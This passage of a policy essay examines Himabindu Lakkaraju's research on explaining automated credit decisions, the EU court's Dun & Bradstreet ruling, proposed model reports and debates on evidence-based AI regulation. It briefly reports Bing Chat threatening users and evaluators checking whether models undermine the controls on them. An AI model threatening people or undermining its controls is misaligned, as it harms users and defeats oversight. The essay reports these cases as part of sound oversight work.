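This result fits Lakkaraju's case better than the working paper's summary implies, because students who got accurate information mostly rejected a bad model. It also shows how much depends on explanations being faithful to the model. In a follow-up with six other participants, who could explore several explanations themselves, only one trusted the model.

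Experiments on actual decisions have had more mixed results. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI system's help. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73 percent of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The average gain was about 3.3 points. But the explanations were equally persuasive whether or not the advice was correct, so students did worse in the cases where Lakkaraju wants a person to overrule the tool.

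Explanations that draw attention to possible bias can also fail to improve decisions. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted factors relevant to the task. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, but those decisions were no more accurate.

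The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that factory workers looking for defective products, and radiologists looking for lung lesions, did better when the AI's predictions came with explanations. The factory workers' median error rate fell to a fifth of what it was without them. They may have benefited because they could check the explanation against the product in front of them. A loan officer can't check in the same way whether an applicant's income drove her score.

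### Rival views on a duty to explain

Venkatasubramanian, Lakkaraju's co-author on the working paper, is more optimistic than she is. He told Time in 2023 that Congress should demand explainable systems but not "micromanage the explainability tools used", and should leave the methods to innovation. This would let the law keep up with research. But if the law doesn't specify which question an explanation must answer, a lender can choose between a sensitivity ranking and a contribution ranking, which can give the same applicant different reasons.

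Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's non-profit research lab, expected such a law either to stifle innovation, because developers of the most complex systems could not comply, or to go unenforced, as she said had happened with the GDPR. She said interpreting neural networks with the available tools was like "tea leaf reading". Her criticism concerned complex systems and applies much less to an ordinary credit model with 20 inputs.

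In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which the working paper cites, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges developers to avoid the problem by using inherently interpretable models. Oesterling and colleagues reply that simple models may be less accurate, but the disagreement study by Krishna and colleagues gives Rudin some support. They trained four kinds of model on the two datasets about people, and the simplest, logistic regression, did at least as well as the neural network.

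| Share of correct predictions | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 84% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| German Credit | 74% | 69% | 75% | 70% |

The German Credit test covered only 200 people, so a four-point gap is eight people and could be chance. These datasets are also small, and a large bank with richer records might gain more from a complex model. Still, a lender that wants to use a model nobody can read should first have to show that it is more accurate.

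Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, object on different grounds. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't use against it. Companies can generally make post hoc explanations misrepresent their models. Bordt and colleagues argue that even without deliberate deception, a bank has wide discretion over what explanation to give, because there is no single true reason for a complex model's output. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person, any of which a bank could send.

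They conclude that post hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims in such disputes, and that examiners should often test a system's decisions directly. They add that society should forbid the complex model if it will not allow the company any discretion. Their argument is strong against explanations that claim to give the reason for a refusal. It is weaker against recourse, because an applicant can still hold a bank to what it told her, even though the bank may choose the counterfactual that suits it best.

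### What the Court of Justice requires

European judges have had to decide what counts as a sufficient explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case that began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

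Hooker's worry about enforcement was reasonable. An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019, but the authority that had to enforce the ruling refused to act, even though the company had told the woman in the case nothing more. The case reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian decision.

The court requires the company to explain what it "actually applied" to the woman's data, which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out a full list of the computer's steps. The court does not accept complexity as an excuse, so a lender cannot defend itself by saying that its model is too hard to explain, even if many computer scientists would agree.

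A company also cannot escape the duty to explain simply by claiming trade secrets. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to withhold protected information must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues, since someone other than the company can examine the evidence.

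The court's suggestion that a counterfactual could be enough is the most practical part of the ruling, because computer scientists can produce and check one. But the court did not say which of many possible counterfactuals a company should choose.

### What a duty can secure

A legal duty can reliably ensure that companies tell people when software was used to make a decision about them. A rejected job applicant may not know whether a recruiter read her application or software ranked it last, and the company can tell her without using any explanation method.

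A duty to explain can also give people grounds for appeal. If a lender has to list the data it used, an applicant may notice a debt she has already repaid. She can challenge that error even if nobody can say exactly how much the debt lowered her score.

A legal duty to explain can secure recourse that someone can test. If a lender says that another $10,000 of income would have led to approval, a regulator can rerun the application through the same model with that change and see whether it is approved. Oesterling and colleagues recommend giving a range where one applies, such as an extra $10,000 to $15,000. No equally direct test exists for a list of the most important factors, because researchers usually have no correct list to compare it with.

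For that reason, a duty to explain cannot by itself guarantee that people receive the true reasons for a complex model's decision. It also cannot prove that a lender does not discriminate, because a letter to one applicant does not show how the lender treated other applicants. To check for discrimination, a regulator would need the lender's decisions for whole groups of applicants.

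## What the group asks of lawmakers and companies

Oesterling and colleagues propose that every provider of an automated system publish a standard report that would supply such group-level evidence. Regulators could use the report to check compliance, and customers could use it to compare systems or decide to ask for a human instead.

The report would name the type of model, describe its training data, and state its purpose and intended users. It would give test results, including measures of fairness and privacy, and describe how the provider produces explanations and how valid they are. The provider would keep the report up to date for as long as the system runs. Oesterling and colleagues suggest building on existing templates, such as model cards, which summarise a model's uses and performance, and datasheets, which document a dataset's purpose and collection.

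A short report on an invented loan-approval model might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) with 20 inputs; approves scores above 0.50 |
| Training data | 60,000 loans made from 2017 to 2021; no refused applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid |
| Intended use | Personal loans of up to $25,000; not mortgages or business loans |
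| Accuracy | Right about repayment for 88 percent of 10,000 loans made in 2022; predicting that everyone repays would have been right for 84 percent |
| Fairness | Among borrowers who repaid, the model would have approved 95 percent of those under 60 and 89 percent of those aged 60 or over |
| Privacy | Uses income, debts, employment and payment history; no differential privacy; full retraining every quarter removes deleted records |
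| Explanations | Counterfactuals, given as a range where one applies; all 1,000 in a sample led to approval when rerun, and 930 still did after the next retraining |
| Human review | Any refused applicant can ask a trained loan officer to decide afresh |
| Updates | Last retrained on 1 October 2026; monthly comparison of new applications with the training data |

The model's accuracy is 88 percent, only four percentage points higher than approving everyone would have achieved. It rejects 11 percent of reliable older borrowers but only 5 percent of reliable younger ones, even though the fairness figures look close.

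The scheme does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues also want outside audits with standardised tests, but they set no pass mark. They say that a provider whose system fails should tell all its users and fix the system or withdraw it. They do not ask the lender to report how well an inherently interpretable model would have done on the same loans, though this would be easy to add.

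They expect adoption to require regulation and enforcement. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a reason why voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A company that voluntarily records its problems therefore takes a risk that a less candid competitor avoids.

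Food labelling is a familiar duty to disclose. Casper and colleagues call it process regulation, which governs how a company works, as opposed to substantive regulation, such as a ban on an ingredient. The standard report would also be process regulation, but it would be harder to enforce. Food makers report the same quantities in the same units, and a laboratory can check them by testing a packet from a shop. A lender could choose the definition of fairness that made it look best, and outsiders can't obtain its credit model to test it. A reporting law would therefore have to specify the measures and give an inspector access to the model and the loan records.

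### Dialogue and academic careers

In the AI2050 interview, Lakkaraju asked for more dialogue between the policymakers who draft rules and the researchers who audit models, so that they can work out together what is feasible. She also wants universities to reward this work. She says academics now have to wonder whether another machine-learning paper would have helped their careers more than a meeting with policymakers, even if the meeting led to a change in regulation.

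Her complaint about incentives has some support. Bommasani (2025) observes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI researchers give surveys of existing work less prestige than new findings, although policymakers need such surveys to make sense of the evidence. The group's own working paper is such a survey. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers stressed performance far more than user rights or ethical principles.

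More dialogue could prevent some badly drafted rules, for instance if legislators learn that "explain the decision" can mean several things. But it matters who takes part. Casper and colleagues also cite research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or taken their money, as Lakkaraju has. Her proposal does not address how policymakers should allow for this.

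### The evidence dilemma

In July 2025 Lakkaraju and 19 other researchers published a broader set of requests in *Science*. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Evidence at the Core* lists the co-authors, who include Venkatasubramanian and the lead author, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. The *Science* article therefore records what 20 people could agree on rather than AI4LIFE's own programme.

It starts from an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments that act before they understand a risk may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for better evidence, the public may be exposed to harm in the meantime. The researchers' way out is to adopt policies that themselves produce evidence. Bommasani says in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that this is how to avoid "being paralyzed by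 the lack of high-quality evidence". They make six recommendations to policymakers:

- Encourage developers to test models before release and to let outsiders test them too. Both sides should disclose the conditions, such as who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they could report bad results.
- Require major AI companies to tell the public, as well as governments, more about their safety practices. Journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to spot harm.
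- Monitor harm after release, for example through a database of incidents. There is still no precise standard for what counts as an incident or who must report it.
- Protect outside researchers who act in good faith. Testing a model's safeguards often means trying to break them, which can violate the company's terms of service and lead to a ban or a lawsuit.
- Give priority to measures with good evidence behind them, wherever in the chain of events they apply. Against biological weapons, this might mean stricter checks by companies that sell biological materials, which would help even if AI added no new danger.
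- Set up processes through which scientists can reach a consensus and state where they remain uncertain.

Lakkaraju's earlier work was mostly about whether a lender can explain one refusal to one applicant. The recommendations in *Science* are about what companies, governments and the public know about a whole system and its effects. But the article mainly concerns general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, and not all of its remedies transfer to lending. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, so an outside researcher may need only legal protection, but to test a bank's credit model she needs the bank to give her access.

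### Whether demands for evidence delay regulation

Lakkaraju and 16 co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". This earlier version of the argument drew sharp criticism.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so waiting for it favours inaction. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others come without warning, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful missions. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

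They conclude that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because governments learn about the risks through registration, risk assessments and incident reports. They list 15 such measures. As of February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, a national AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments.

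They also allege a conflict of interest. Five of the 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and the 2024 article did not disclose those ties. Lakkaraju is not among the five. The *Science* article does list its authors' outside positions.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Bommasani and colleagues had already supported transparency requirements and suggested a registry of capable models, both of which are process regulation. The two sides differ more clearly on how to decide which models such rules should cover. Bommasani and colleagues wanted rigorous studies before governments settled this, because no solid evidence supported the existing thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues think a crude threshold is good enough for a reporting duty, because the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Casper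 and colleagues have the better argument on registration, which is cheap, but a badly chosen threshold would matter more for a full independent assessment, which costs more.

The *Science* article omits the sentence about a high evidentiary standard. It acknowledges that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction, gives the same examples of tobacco and fossil fuels, and cites Casper and colleagues. Its main answer to this problem is its recommendations, most of which a government can adopt before it knows how large a risk is. It also suggests agreeing in advance which findings would lead to which policies, but it leaves the details to future work and doesn't say how much evidence should trigger binding limits. A government could therefore follow all six recommendations and still put off substantive rules indefinitely.

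Companies could use Lakkaraju's research to argue that no law should require explanations until explanation methods are reliable. She does not draw that conclusion, and most of the standard report does not depend on those methods.

### Outside testing and disclosure by late 2026

Anthropic has since moved towards the first recommendation. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

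A month later, OpenAI announced similar but narrower arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour.

The terms are close to what the *Science* authors asked for on testing conditions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to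 confirm something, Apollo can say so.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. These criticisms are fair, and both companies' arrangements are voluntary.

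The *Science* paper recommended testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. That now looks too narrow, because developers may use a model internally for months before anyone outside tests it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because a model can do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that examined this danger, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

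Governments now require some testing and disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and fine their providers, so outside scrutiny in the EU no longer depends entirely on a company's consent. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law matches the second recommendation, but it covers a narrow set of risks and does not require outside testing.

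Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It instead shows this information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise for security secrets, but it is less convincing for commercial ones because the public has to trust the company's judgment about what to withhold.

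None of these announcements credits AI4LIFE or the *Science* article. Three of Lakkaraju's co-authors, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, had led an expert group that advised California's governor on regulating such models, but their influence is not evidence that Lakkaraju had any.

Progress on scientific consensus is harder to judge. Bommasani wrote in 2025 that there was no established process for reaching consensus on AI policy, and proposed that the NeurIPS conference start one modelled on the UN's climate panel. That panel's authors try to reach agreement through discussion and do not vote. Where they can't agree, they state their uncertainty in standard terms and publish the dissent. Bommasani conceded that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI industry money, but thought conflict-of-interest rules could manage the problem. The United Nations has also created a scientific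 panel on AI, partly inspired by the climate one. Bommasani considered its function unclear and thought President Trump's opposition might put it at risk.
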